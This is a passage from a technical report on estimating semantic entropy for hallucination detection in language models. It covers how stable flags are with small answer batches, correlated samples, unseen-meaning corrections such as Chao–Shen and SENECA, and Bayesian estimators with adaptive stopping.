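McCabe and colleagues' measurements at N = 10 give a root-mean-square error of 0.30 nats for Gemma 3 on HotpotQA and 1.43 nats for Mistral on BioASQ. The average of |e| cannot exceed these values. If 20% of questions lie in each nat of entropy around the threshold, and the errors there are typical of the whole set, then at most 6% of flags would differ from those based on the 100-sample reference for Gemma 3, and at most 29% for Mistral.

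The bound suggests that flags would be steadier if we reduced the error or moved the threshold to a value that few questions have. Moving the threshold takes less compute, but it is hard to choose the new value from small batches. At N = 5, no observed score lies between 0 and 0.50, so a histogram of scores has a gap there for any set of questions, even one whose true entropies mostly fall in that range.

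### What stability studies have measured

The closest published measurements come from automatic grading. Li, Filippov and colleagues (*How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, 2026) had 14 language models grade student answers five times each. They computed 14 measures of disagreement between the repeated gradings, using the first two gradings, then three, four and all five. At each step they recorded how much each measure changed and how well its new ranking of student answers matched the previous one.

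Discrete semantic entropy was the least stable of the 14 measures on both tests. Its average rank was 13.57 for changes in value and 12.84 for changes in ranking, where 1 is the most stable. The entropy of the grades themselves uses the same formula but ranked much better, at 5.30 and 4.51. The difference is probably because semantic entropy groups whole grading outputs by two-way entailment, and long explanations seldom imply each other. If every explanation forms its own cluster, the score rises from ln 2 to ln 5 as the batch grows from two to five, even if all the grades agree.

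These results are ranks, so they do not measure how often a flag would change. Each batch also contained the whole of the previous one, and two fresh batches would usually differ more. Stability alone is not enough to recommend a measure. One based on word overlap had the steadiest values, with an average rank of 1.89, but its average rank on AUROC was 8.00. The entropy of the grades came first on AUROC, with an average rank of 4.71.

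*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) collected 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for every combination of model and dataset. Splitting each prompt's answers into ten batches of ten would allow a direct count of how often the flag changes between batches, but the study used the answers to compare estimators by AUROC.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports some reversals without counting them. Several candidates for its set of difficult forecasting and decision questions produced disagreement in one run and unanimity in another, at a temperature of 0.7. The answers to a dilemma about data sharing between five firms alternated between one dominant choice and an even spread. The paper interprets these reversals as a sign of deep uncertainty in the model, but small batches would also produce some of them by chance.

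*How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) measured scatter in the entropy of the next word in a story, over a much wider range of sample sizes, from 2 to 2,048. It resampled each set of words 1,000 times and divided the standard deviation of the entropy by its mean. This ratio became reasonably stable only near 512 samples. A short factual answer has far fewer plausible meanings than a sentence has plausible next words, so 512 is not a target for hallucination detectors. For the 90/10 question, the same ratio is 80% at N = 10 and 9% at N = 512.

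Results for a whole dataset can stay steady while individual flags change. Suppose a ten-sample detector with a threshold of 0.4 runs twice on a thousand questions, all with a 90/10 split. Each run flags about 264 questions, give or take 14, but only about 70 get a flag both times.

Several studies of systems that ask a model for a verdict directly have found that scores can be stable across runs even when individual verdicts change. These systems do not compare repeated answers, so their error rates do not carry over to consistency-based detectors. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran security scanners three times on the same add-ons for AI agents. The F1 score, which combines the share of threats caught with the share of alarms that were correct, had a standard deviation below 0.02 in 23 of 28 settings, but two of the scanners gave substantially inconsistent verdicts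 on individual add-ons. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored clinical summaries five times. The intraclass correlation, which measures the consistency of numerical scores, was at least 0.88 for every model and prompt. Agreement on the exact category varied much more, with Fleiss's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.32 to 1.00.

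The errors a detector misses can vary from run to run as much as its false alarms do. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used a model to check medical claims against published guidelines. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the true hallucinations, and three runs together caught between 71% and 80%.

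### When the samples are not independent

The calculations so far assume that the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Suppose the rarer meaning has a probability of 5% on some days and 15% on others, equally often, perhaps because the provider switches between two versions of the model. The average is still 10%, but the true entropy is 0.20 nats on a 5% day and 0.42 on a 15% day. With a threshold of 0.4, a very large batch will almost always raise a flag on a 15% day and almost never on a 5% day. The flags from two such batches, drawn on randomly chosen days, will differ about half the time, and drawing more samples on each day will not reduce that disagreement.

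Samples from the same day now resemble each other slightly more than samples from different days, with a correlation ρ of 0.028 in this example. For estimating the average share of the rarer meaning, N samples from one day are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten samples are equivalent to 8 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 27, and no number is equivalent to more than 36. A shift of this size matters little at the usual batch sizes but removes most of the benefit of a large batch.

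Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether commercial models give the same result each time they receive an identical request. The models acted as judges, rating or ranking solutions to arithmetic problems, so this is again evidence about direct verdicts. In the first campaign, repeated rankings had a Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.40, below the 0.90 the researchers had required in advance. More sampling did not solve the problem, as none of 500 simulations of a design with 748,000 calls met the requirement.

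Part of the cause is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the rounding in its calculations. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to prevent this. The software helped when traffic was light, but heavy traffic raised disagreement 8.4-fold. Tiny numerical changes could reverse the rankings because some candidates' scores differed by far less than the noise. A consistency-based detector is less affected, since changing a meaning's probability from 10% to 10.001% has almost no effect on a batch sampled at temperature 1.

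Their results also showed little drift from day to day over the period they tested. Identical requests agreed at 0.805 when repeated on the same day and at 0.800 when repeated on different days. Other faults were systematic, so averaging cannot remove them. The judges' ratings depended on which label stood for "correct", and this effect was as large as the difference the researchers wanted to measure. Similarly, a question whose wording favours one answer would push every sample in a batch towards that answer.

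Zhu and Zhang note that vendors themselves say a fixed model name does not guarantee fixed behaviour. Sampling over several days would average out such changes, but the result may not describe the model that gave the answer. In the 5% and 15% example, the pooled samples have an entropy of 0.33 nats and raise no flag, even though an answer given on a 15% day comes from a distribution that should raise one.

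## Correcting for answers that were never sampled

A naturalist who nets ten beetles of five species has good reason to think that the wood holds more than five. Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. It also arises with sampled answers, because a batch may not include every meaning the model could produce. The plug-in estimate is calculated as if it did.

The same problem arises with vocabulary. Efron and Thisted (1976) asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 31,534 different words, and 14,376 of them appear only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more, but found that no upper limit is possible, because any number of words could be too rare to appear in the sample.

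### The chance that the next answer is new

The missing mass is the total probability of the meanings that did not appear in the batch. It is also the chance that one more answer would have a new meaning. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a simple estimate of it, which he credited largely to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ f₁/N,

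where f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once. Suppose ten answers form clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three meanings appear once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.3.

One way to see why this works is to hold out one answer at a time:

1. Remove one answer from the batch and treat it as the next answer after the other N − 1.
2. Its meaning is new to the others only if it appeared exactly once in the full batch.
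3. Repeating this for every answer gives f₁ new meanings in N trials, a rate of f₁/N.

A meaning with probability p appears exactly once among N answers with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N and summing over all meanings gives Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is the average missing mass of a batch of N − 1 answers. A batch of N answers misses slightly less, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a limit of 1/N on this bias. At N = 10, the formula gives a tighter limit of 0.04.

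The estimate for a single batch can still be badly wrong. For the 90/10 question from the previous section, if a ten-answer batch lacks the rare meaning, the true missing mass is 0.1, but the estimate is 0 because no meaning appears exactly once. If the rare meaning appears exactly once, the estimate is 0.1 although nothing is missing. The estimate is wrong in about three batches out of four, even though its average over all batches (0.039) is close to the true average (0.035).

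Good warned that his results apply better when f₁ is large. His full method also assigns separate probabilities to meanings that appear once, twice and so on, by comparing the numbers of meanings at neighbouring counts. In the batch above, no meaning appears three times, so the raw formula would assign zero probability to the one that appears twice. Good smoothed the counts first to avoid such zeros, but ten answers provide almost no counts to smooth.

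### Two definitions of coverage

For Good, the coverage of a sample is the total probability of the species in it, which is one minus the missing mass. McCabe and colleagues define coverage differently, as the share of all possible meanings that appeared: k/K, where k is the number of meanings in the batch. They then set this share equal to the Good–Turing estimate, 1 − f₁/N, and solve for K:

K ≈ kN/(N − f₁).

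For the batch with clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, this gives 5 × 10/7, or 7.1 possible meanings.

The two kinds of coverage are equal only if the meanings in the batch have the same average probability as all the meanings. This holds when every meaning is equally likely. Usually the batch contains the more common meanings, so their share of the total probability is larger than their share of the number of meanings, and the formula underestimates K.

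The error can be large. In section 2's example, one common meaning had 90% of the probability and a hundred rare ones shared the rest. Suppose nine of ten sampled answers have the common meaning and the tenth has a rare one. The batch covers 90% of the probability but only 2% of the meanings. The formula estimates K as 2.2, but the true value is 101. In this report, coverage means the share of probability unless the text says otherwise.

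### Two ways to raise the score

The oldest correction adds back the first-order bias from section 2, (K − 1)/(2N). Since K is unknown, the Miller–Madow estimator uses the number of meanings seen:

Miller–Madow = plug-in + (k − 1)/(2N).

The batch with clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 has a plug-in score of 1.36 nats. The Miller–Madow correction adds 4/20, which raises the score to 1.56.

The correction works well when the batch contains most of the meanings. With five equally likely meanings and ten answers, it shrinks the average bias from −0.23 to −0.06 nats. It does little for meanings that rarely appear. In the example with a hundred rare meanings, a ten-answer batch contains only about one of them, so on average the correction adds 0.05 nats to an estimate that is 0.47 nats too low.

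The Chao–Shen estimator tries to account for the missing meanings. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, describe its two steps:

1. Multiply every observed frequency by the estimated coverage, C = 1 − f₁/N, so that the frequencies no longer use up all the probability. Call the results p̂.
2. Compute −p̂ ln p̂ for each meaning seen, and divide it by 1 − (1 − p̂)^N, the chance that a meaning with probability p̂ appears in the batch at all.

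The sum of the results is the estimate:

Chao–Shen = −Σ p̂ ln p̂ / (1 − (1 − p̂)^N).

The division, known as Horvitz–Thompson weighting, lets the meanings that appeared stand in for similar ones that did not. If a meaning had only a 50% chance of appearing, there was probably another like it that did not appear, so the division doubles the contribution of the one that did.

| Answers in the cluster | Frequency | Scaled by 0.7 | Chance of appearing | Contribution (nats) |
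|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 1 (three clusters) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.36 each |

The total is 1.81 nats, 0.45 above the plug-in score. The first cluster has five times as many answers as the last, but the two contribute almost the same amount to it. At N = 10, any scaled probability between about 0.05 and 0.45 contributes between 0.35 and 0.38 nats. The Chao–Shen score of a ten-answer batch is therefore often close to 0.36 times the number of meanings seen, and a moderate error in the coverage estimate hardly changes it.

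Corrected scores need their own threshold. The ten answers about the painter's birthplace, in clusters of 6, 3 and 1, score 0.90 nats with the plug-in estimator and 1.06 with Chao–Shen. With a threshold of 1.0, the same answers pass on the first score and fail on the second.

### Where Chao–Shen breaks down

If all ten answers have different meanings, f₁ equals N and the estimated coverage is zero. Every term of the formula becomes 0 × ln 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. McCabe and Huang used the estimator from the Python library infomeasure, which replaces f₁ with N − 1 in this case. The coverage is then 0.1 and the score is 4.82 nats, the entropy of about 124 equally likely meanings.

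That number comes from the library's rule more than from the data. The model with 500 equally likely meanings in section 2 usually produces ten different answers, and a model with 20 equally likely meanings does so 7% of the time. Both then score 4.82, although their true entropies are 6.21 and 3.00. The score is also very sensitive to a single match. If two of the ten answers agree, the Chao–Shen score falls from 4.82 to 3.81, while the plug-in score falls only from 2.30 to 2.16.

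If no meaning appears exactly once, the estimated coverage is 1 and Chao–Shen does not change the frequencies. The division still raises the score slightly, from 0.673 to 0.675 for clusters of 6 and 4, and from 0.50 to 0.54 for clusters of 8 and 2. A unanimous batch scores 0 under both Miller–Madow and Chao–Shen, so neither correction can help with the 35% of ten-answer batches for the 90/10 question in which the rare meaning is absent.

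The correction can also magnify sorting errors. When the checker fails to recognise a paraphrase, it often puts that answer in a cluster of its own, which the correction treats as evidence of unseen meanings. If ten answers all mean the same thing but the checker splits one off, the true entropy is 0, the plug-in score is 0.33 and the Chao–Shen score is 0.53.

### The hybrid estimator

McCabe and colleagues address some of these failures with a second estimate of K that does not depend on sharp clusters. For each pair of answers, the software averages the entailment checker's probabilities that the first implies the second and that the second implies the first. It uses these averages as the weights of a network linking the answers. It then adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how tightly the network is connected. The sum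 is 1 if every answer fully implies every other, N if no answer implies any other, and somewhere in between if the answers partially agree, so it works as a count of meanings that can take fractional values.

The hybrid estimate of K is the larger of this sum and the Good–Turing value, kN/(N − f₁). When every meaning appears once, the Good–Turing value is undefined, so the hybrid uses the sum alone. The hybrid entropy is the Chao–Shen formula with k/K as the coverage. It equals the ordinary Chao–Shen score whenever the Good–Turing value is larger than the sum.

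The differences therefore appear mostly where Chao–Shen is weakest. For ten different answers and an estimated K of ten, the hybrid score is 3.54 nats, compared with 4.82 for Chao–Shen. With clusters of 8 and 2, increasing the estimate of K from two to three raises the hybrid score from 0.54 to 0.69. Even a unanimous batch can score above zero. If the checker gives each pair of answers an entailment probability of 0.9, and each answer fully implies itself, the estimate of K is 1.10 and the score is 0.09 nats.

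McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators at N = 10 against their 100-answer reference. The ranges below show the mean squared error across their five models.

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

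The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. It cut the squared error for every model by about a third on HotpotQA and by more than half on BioASQ. The typical error on BioASQ, calculated as the square root of the squared error, fell from between 1.28 and 1.43 nats to between 0.83 and 0.91. That is still larger than the 0.69-nat difference in entropy between complete agreement and an even split between two meanings.

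Some of the hybrid's gain may come from how it was tested. The same kind of entailment model groups the answers for the reference and supplies the hybrid's second estimate of K. If that model tends to put paraphrases in separate groups, the reference will be too high, and a hybrid that shares this tendency will match it more closely without being closer to the true entropy.

The hybrid can also overshoot. On POTATO, its average score for Gemma 3 was above the reference because of the three questions from section 2 on which a very rare meaning appeared early. In that section's 99/1 example, if the rare meaning appears once in ten answers, the plug-in score is 0.33 nats, already well above the true entropy of 0.06. Chao–Shen raises it to 0.53 because a meaning that appears only once increases the correction for unseen meanings.

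### SENECA and self-consistent missing mass

McCabe and Huang's estimator, SENECA, keeps the Chao–Shen formula but replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which uses only the number of meanings that appear once. SENECA instead searches for a missing mass consistent with all the cluster sizes.

The average missing mass over many batches is Σ p(1 − p)^N, since each meaning has probability p and is absent from a batch with probability (1 − p)^N. The true probabilities are unknown, but a guess m for the missing mass determines a rough version of them. The meanings that appeared must share 1 − m, so a meaning with observed frequency q gets (1 − m)q. If there are ν unseen meanings and they are equally likely, each gets m/ν. Putting these values into the sum gives

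μ(m) = Σ (1 − m)q [1 − (1 − m)q]^N + m(1 − m/ν)^N,

where the sum covers the meanings that appeared. SENECA chooses the m for which μ(m) = m. At that value, the missing mass someone would expect from the guessed distribution equals the missing mass used to build it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, and a computer can find it by starting from 0.5 and repeatedly adjusting the guess.

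For the batch with clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, suppose there are two unseen meanings. A guess of 0.10 for the missing mass m is too low, and 0.30 is too high. The two sides of the equation are equal at m ≈ 0.204, compared with the Good–Turing estimate of 0.30. The resulting entropy estimates are almost the same, at 1.80 nats for the first and 1.81 for Good–Turing, because the Chao–Shen formula changes little when coverage changes moderately.

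SENECA sets ν by estimating K and subtracting the number of meanings seen. McCabe and Huang limit ν to a range in which they proved that the equation has exactly one solution, which is 1 to 32.4 at N = 10. No special rule is needed any longer when all ten answers differ, since setting ν to the upper limit gives a missing mass of 0.79 and an entropy of 4.23 nats. Both values are still 0 for a unanimous batch.

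McCabe and Huang tried four methods of estimating K. The accuracy of the entropy hardly changed between methods, even though the estimates differed from each other by an average of 38% of the number of meanings seen.

The equation assumes that all unseen meanings are equally likely and that the missing mass of one batch equals the average over all batches. The first assumption rarely holds, but SENECA still does well on several simulated distributions that break it, as described below. McCabe and Huang justify the second with theorems showing that large departures from the average are rare, but smaller departures still matter at N = 10. For the 90/10 question, the missing mass is 0 or 0.1 in practically every batch, while its average is 0.035.

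### Pulling the frequencies together

The James–Stein estimator takes another approach. It averages the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution, in which each of K meanings has probability 1/K:

p̂ = λ/K + (1 − λ)q.

The weight λ runs from 0, which leaves the frequencies alone, to 1, which makes them all equal. Hausser and Strimmer calculate it from the batch:

λ = (1 − Σq²) / ((N − 1) Σ(1/K − q)²).

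The numerator, divided by N − 1, estimates how much the frequencies vary by chance. The sum in the denominator measures how far they are from uniform. If chance alone could explain most of the unevenness, λ is large and the estimator removes most of it. Mixing in the uniform distribution adds some bias to the frequencies, because it describes most data poorly, but removes some of their variance, because it doesn't change from batch to batch.

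The James–Stein method assumes that K, the number of possible meanings, is known, and its score depends on K. For the batch with clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 1.57 nats if K is 5, 1.77 if K is 7, 2.19 if K is 20 and 2.46 if K is 50. Hausser and Strimmer tested the method on distributions with 1,000 possible outcomes and between 10 and 10,000 samples. It did about as well as Chao–Shen, and both did much better than the plug-in and Miller–Madow in most settings. But Hausser and Strimmer gave the estimator the number of outcomes, which nobody could supply for a language model's answers. They report that overstating K by a factor of two did little harm when half of the 1,000 outcomes were impossible, though a user who has seen five meanings may have to choose between 5 and 50.

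### How the estimators compare when the truth is known

McCabe and Huang compared eight estimators on simulated data, where the true entropy is known and no entailment checker is involved. They used eight families of distribution, from uniform to steeply uneven, with K set to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and drew 1,000 batches of ten samples from each of the 72 resulting distributions. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in nats, for four of the estimators. Each range runs from the family with the lowest average error to the family with the highest.

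| Estimator | K from 2 to 10 | K from 20 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.33–0.37 | 0.81–1.39 |
| James–Stein | 0.26–0.32 | 0.67–1.35 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.25–0.33 | 0.57–0.74 |
| SENECA | 0.25–0.33 | 0.49–0.60 |

When K exceeded the number of samples, SENECA had the lowest error of all eight estimators in every family. Compared with the plug-in, it reduced the error most for the uniform distribution, from 1.39 to 0.49, and least for the steepest distribution, from 0.81 to 0.56. When K was at most ten, every correction in the table reduced the error, but none by more than about 0.1 nats. The corrections are therefore of little use in a detector that mostly receives questions with a handful of possible answers.

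When K was at most ten, James–Stein had the lowest error in four of the eight families, all of them uneven. When K was larger, it had some of the highest errors. The value of K that it used probably explains both results. Given the true K, it would be almost exact on uniform distributions, because ten different answers push λ to 1 and the score to ln K. But its error on uniform distributions with K above ten was 1.35, so the benchmark seems to have used the number of meanings in the batch as K, which stops the score from exceeding ln k.

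This ceiling is useful when K is small. If the batch with clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 came from a model with exactly five meanings, the true entropy is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats. James–Stein gives 1.57. Chao–Shen gives 1.81, which is too high because it allows for unsampled meanings that do not exist. When K is 50, every batch misses some meanings, and the ceiling keeps the James–Stein estimate almost as far below the true value as the plug-in estimate.

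With 20 samples, James–Stein was no longer the best choice for small K, and Chao–Shen improved. SENECA's typical error was between 0.18 and 0.26 nats for K up to 20, and between 0.43 and 0.52 nats for K from 40 to 100.

Other comparisons agree that the best estimator depends on the data. La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *To BEE or Not to BEE*, tested 18 estimators on randomly generated distributions. Chao–Shen and a related method, Chao–Wang–Jost, which also uses the number of outcomes that appear twice, approached the true value with the fewest samples. When they estimated how much secret information a small program leaks, a quantity that combines several entropies, the plug-in gave 0.004 and Chao–Shen gave 0.127 from the same 500 samples. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, repeat earlier warnings that Miller–Madow and Chao–Shen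 tend to do poorly when N is small compared with K, and propose a Bayesian method of the kind the next section covers. Chao–Shen's strong result and the warnings about it both fit the simulations, in which it roughly halved the plug-in's error for uniform distributions with K above ten but left a typical error of 0.73 nats.

McCabe and Huang also ran tests on real populations, using records of insects caught in tropical vegetation. They treated each of 58 collections as a complete population and drew between 10 and 50 insects from it. SENECA ranked first overall by error across collections and sample sizes, followed by Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulations, partly because some collections contained few species.

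### What a correction costs in variance

In McCabe and Huang's simulations with K above ten, the estimators with the least bias, such as Chao–Shen, generally had the most variance. The plug-in had the most bias and little variance, and SENECA was in between. The 90/10 question shows how this trade can go wrong. Its true entropy is 0.33 nats, and the exact results for ten answers are:

| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
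|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Miller–Madow | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| James–Stein (K = meanings seen) | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chao–Shen | +0.03 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Every correction reduces the size of the bias but makes the typical error larger. The 35% of batches that are unanimous score 0 under every formula, so a correction can raise the average only by raising the other 65%, which spreads the scores further apart. For example, a batch with one rare answer has a plug-in score of 0.33, which is already correct, but Chao–Shen raises it to 0.53.

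For the model with one common meaning and a hundred rare ones, Chao–Shen cuts the bias from −0.47 to about −0.28 nats but raises the standard deviation from 0.30 to about 0.46, so the typical error stays close to 0.55. The correction clearly helps when many meanings have similar probabilities, because the bias is then large and most batches contain evidence of it.

When averaging entropy over hundreds of questions, for example to compare two models, lower bias helps even if variance increases, because the random errors largely cancel. The score for a single question contains both kinds of error in full. Whether the corrected scores rank wrong answers above right ones more often is a separate question, covered in a later section.

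### How many samples it takes to estimate K

Several of these methods depend on an estimate of K, and there are limits on how good that estimate can be. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1/K, so that K is the largest number of outcomes there could be. They then find three ranges for the number of samples:

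- With many more than K ln K samples, every outcome has probably appeared, and counting them is enough.
- Between K/ln K and K ln K samples, the count is much too low, but a suitable formula can still estimate the number accurately.
- Below the order of K/ln K samples, no formula is consistent, meaning that none is sure to approach the true number as the problem grows.

McCabe and Huang derive a rule of thumb from the last limit. Ten samples exceed K/ln K only while K is at most 35, so they call estimates of K above 35 risky. The theorem fixes the limit only up to a constant factor, so 35 is not a sharp boundary. SENECA's entropy errors remained low at K = 40 and K = 50.

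The assumption about the smallest probability is harder to accept for a language model. Without it, the number of unseen outcomes has no upper limit, as Efron and Thisted found with Shakespeare. A model sampled at temperature 1 gives some probability to every token, so almost any answer is possible and the true K is enormous. Discarding unlikely tokens reduces K, but the probabilities still multiply over the length of an answer, so some meanings remain extremely rare.

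Entropy is less affected by these rare meanings than K is. Suppose a model has two equally likely meanings, and we spread 0.1% of the probability over a thousand new ones. K rises from 2 to 1,002, while the entropy rises by only 0.01 nats. Entropy is harder to correct when the missing probability is large. If a batch misses 30% of the probability, that share adds 0.36 nats to the entropy if it belongs to one meaning and 1.74 if it belongs to a hundred equally likely ones. Ten answers can suggest that 30% is missing, but they give very little information about how many meanings share it.

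## Using prior knowledge, answer probabilities and adaptive stopping to save samples

Chao–Shen and SENECA give every unanimous batch a score of 0, whether the model was certain or its other meanings failed to appear by chance. A detector often has information that could separate these cases, such as how many meanings similar questions have produced or what probability the model gave each answer. It can also draw more answers for some questions than for others. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses all of this.

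### A belief about the entropy

A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior, which specifies how plausible each distribution over meanings is, and updates it after each answer. Ciosek and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which covers every way of dividing the probability among K meanings. Its one setting, α, works like α imaginary answers for each meaning. When α is 1, all divisions are equally plausible at first, and smaller values make uneven divisions more plausible. If a batch has cⱼ answers with meaning j, the estimator replaces α with aⱼ = α + cⱼ for that meaning.

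Each plausible distribution has its own entropy, so a belief about the distribution is also a belief about the entropy. The score is the average of that belief:

expected entropy = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (aⱼ/A) ψ(aⱼ + 1),

where A is the sum of the aⱼ, or Kα + N, and the sum includes meanings that did not appear. The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function. For a whole number n, ψ(n + 1) equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant, and the constant cancels in this formula.

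Suppose K is 2, α is 1 and both sampled answers name Lyon. Then the aⱼ are 3 and 1, and A is 4.

1. The first term is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12.
2. Lyon contributes 3/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/8, and the unseen meaning contributes 1/4 × 1 = 1/4.
3. The expected entropy is 25/12 − 11/8 − 1/4 = 11/24, or 0.46 nats.

If two answers agree, the plug-in estimate is 0. If they disagree, the plug-in estimate is 0.69 and the Bayesian score is 0.58. The Bayesian score is 0.50 before any answers, so two answers move it only slightly. Ten unanimous answers lower it to 0.25.

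With so few answers, the score depends heavily on the assumptions. Two agreeing answers score 0.46 nats if K is 2, 1.24 if K is 5 and 1.89 if K is 10. With K at 2, they score 0.33 when α is 0.5 and 0.10 when α is 0.1. Ciosek and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 on one model and dataset, found that AUROC barely changed, and used 0.5 everywhere else. AUROC stays the same when every question's score shifts by the same amount, so this result does not help someone who needs the entropy value itself.

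### What the answer probabilities add

The probabilities the model assigns to its sampled answers set a lower limit on the probability of each meaning. If "Lyon" has probability 0.5 and "In Lyon" has probability 0.2, the meaning they share has a probability of at least 0.7. The probability may be higher, because the sample may not include every wording of that meaning. The estimator discards every distribution that violates one of these limits and averages the entropy over the rest.

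The closed formula no longer applies, so the computer draws many distributions from the allowed region and weights each by its plausibility. In the experiments, estimating the entropies took only about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, while generating the answers took over a week on one graphics processor.

These limits make a single answer informative. From counts alone, the first answer cannot change the score, because one answer always forms one cluster of one. With the probability known, the expected entropy for K = 2 and α = 1 is:

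| Probability of the one sampled answer | Expected entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |

If one answer has probability 0.95, all other meanings together have at most 5%, so with only two meanings the entropy cannot exceed 0.20. A low probability is much less informative, since the model may have many other wordings for the same meaning. When every question starts from the same prior belief, the one-sample score depends only on the probability of the sampled answer, so it does not need the entailment checker to compare answers.

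The limits must also explain the method's advantage at a fixed batch size of two. From counts alone, the Bayesian estimator gives every pair of agreeing answers the same score and every disagreeing pair a higher one, so it ranks the questions exactly as the plug-in estimator does. Distinguishing between agreeing pairs requires the answer probabilities.

A service that returns only text, without answer probabilities, therefore removes most of the benefit. The semantic entropy detector in the benchmark by Li and colleagues weights all answers equally when their probabilities are missing, which amounts to counting them. The Bayesian estimator can use its closed formula instead, but then it cannot rank questions from a single answer.

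The limits also fail if the probabilities are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues average over tokens, which would give a value of 0.5 to an answer of four tokens that each have probability 0.5. The answer's actual probability is 0.06, so using 0.5 as a lower limit could exclude the true distribution. Ciosek and colleagues also found a bug in the earlier code, which left out the probability of the token that ends an answer, so the probabilities of the sampled answers sometimes added up to more than 1.

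### Learning how many meanings to expect

Because the number of meanings, K, is unknown, Ciosek and colleagues set aside 200 training prompts and recorded how often each value of K occurred. For a new question, they rule out any K smaller than the number of meanings already seen, compute the expected entropy for each remaining K, and average the results, weighted by the training frequencies.

Suppose half of the training prompts had two meanings and half had five. With α = 1, two agreeing answers score 0.46 assuming two meanings and 1.24 assuming five, for an average of 0.85.

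The sampled answers rule out values that are too small but do not otherwise change these weights. Ten unanimous answers are 36 times as likely with two meanings as with five, but the estimator still gives both possibilities equal weight and scores the batch at 0.54 nats. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule would lower the score to 0.27 nats.

The saving depends on new questions resembling the training prompts. A prior learned from questions with one or two possible answers would put too much weight on low entropy for a request to name a piece by Beethoven, which has many possible answers. If a batch contained more meanings than any training prompt had, the prior would give zero probability to every value of K that fits the batch. The experiments used the same dataset and model for the training and test prompts, so they did not test how well a prior transfers to others.

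Learning the prior also uses samples. The training set had 100 answers per prompt, for a total of 20,000. A detector that then saves about five answers per question would have saved as many samples as the training used after about 4,000 questions.

### When to stop sampling

The variance of the belief about the entropy measures how much the plausible values still differ. The detector draws answers one at a time and stops when this variance falls to a chosen limit. (The inequality for this rule is reversed in the first preprint.) The variance has two parts: the average variance within each value of K, and the variance between the scores for different values of K. In the example with two or five meanings, the second part alone is 0.15 after two agreeing answers.

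In 2023, Wang, Yan and colleagues applied a stopping rule of this kind to the retrieval of outside evidence in *Hallucination Detection for Generative Large Language Models by Bayesian Sequential Estimation*. Ciosek and colleagues later applied one to the model's own answers, and they describe it as giving harder prompts more samples.

Harder does not simply mean that the answers disagree. With K fixed at 2, α = 1 and a limit of 0.03, the rule behaves as follows:

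- If the first answer has a known probability of 0.95, the entropy lies between 0 and 0.20. The variance is at most 0.01, and sampling stops at once.
- If the first two answers disagree, the variance is 0.016 and sampling stops there.
- If the answers agree but their probabilities are unknown, the variance after two is 0.040, and it takes eight unanimous answers to reach the limit.

A detector needs more samples when the sampled answers agree than when they differ, because a small change in the probabilities of the meanings changes entropy a lot when one meaning dominates and only a little when the split is nearly even. Two different answers make a fairly even split plausible, and all fairly even splits have similar entropies.

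The variance measures certainty under the assumed prior, so it can be low even when the estimate is far from the true entropy. A model that has learned a misconception may give it a probability of 0.95, and the rule then stops after one answer and returns a low score. The low variety of answers from instruction-tuned models, which *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* notes, would have the same effect. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that token probabilities and disagreement between answers miss different errors, but that consistent, confident mistakes remain hard to detect.

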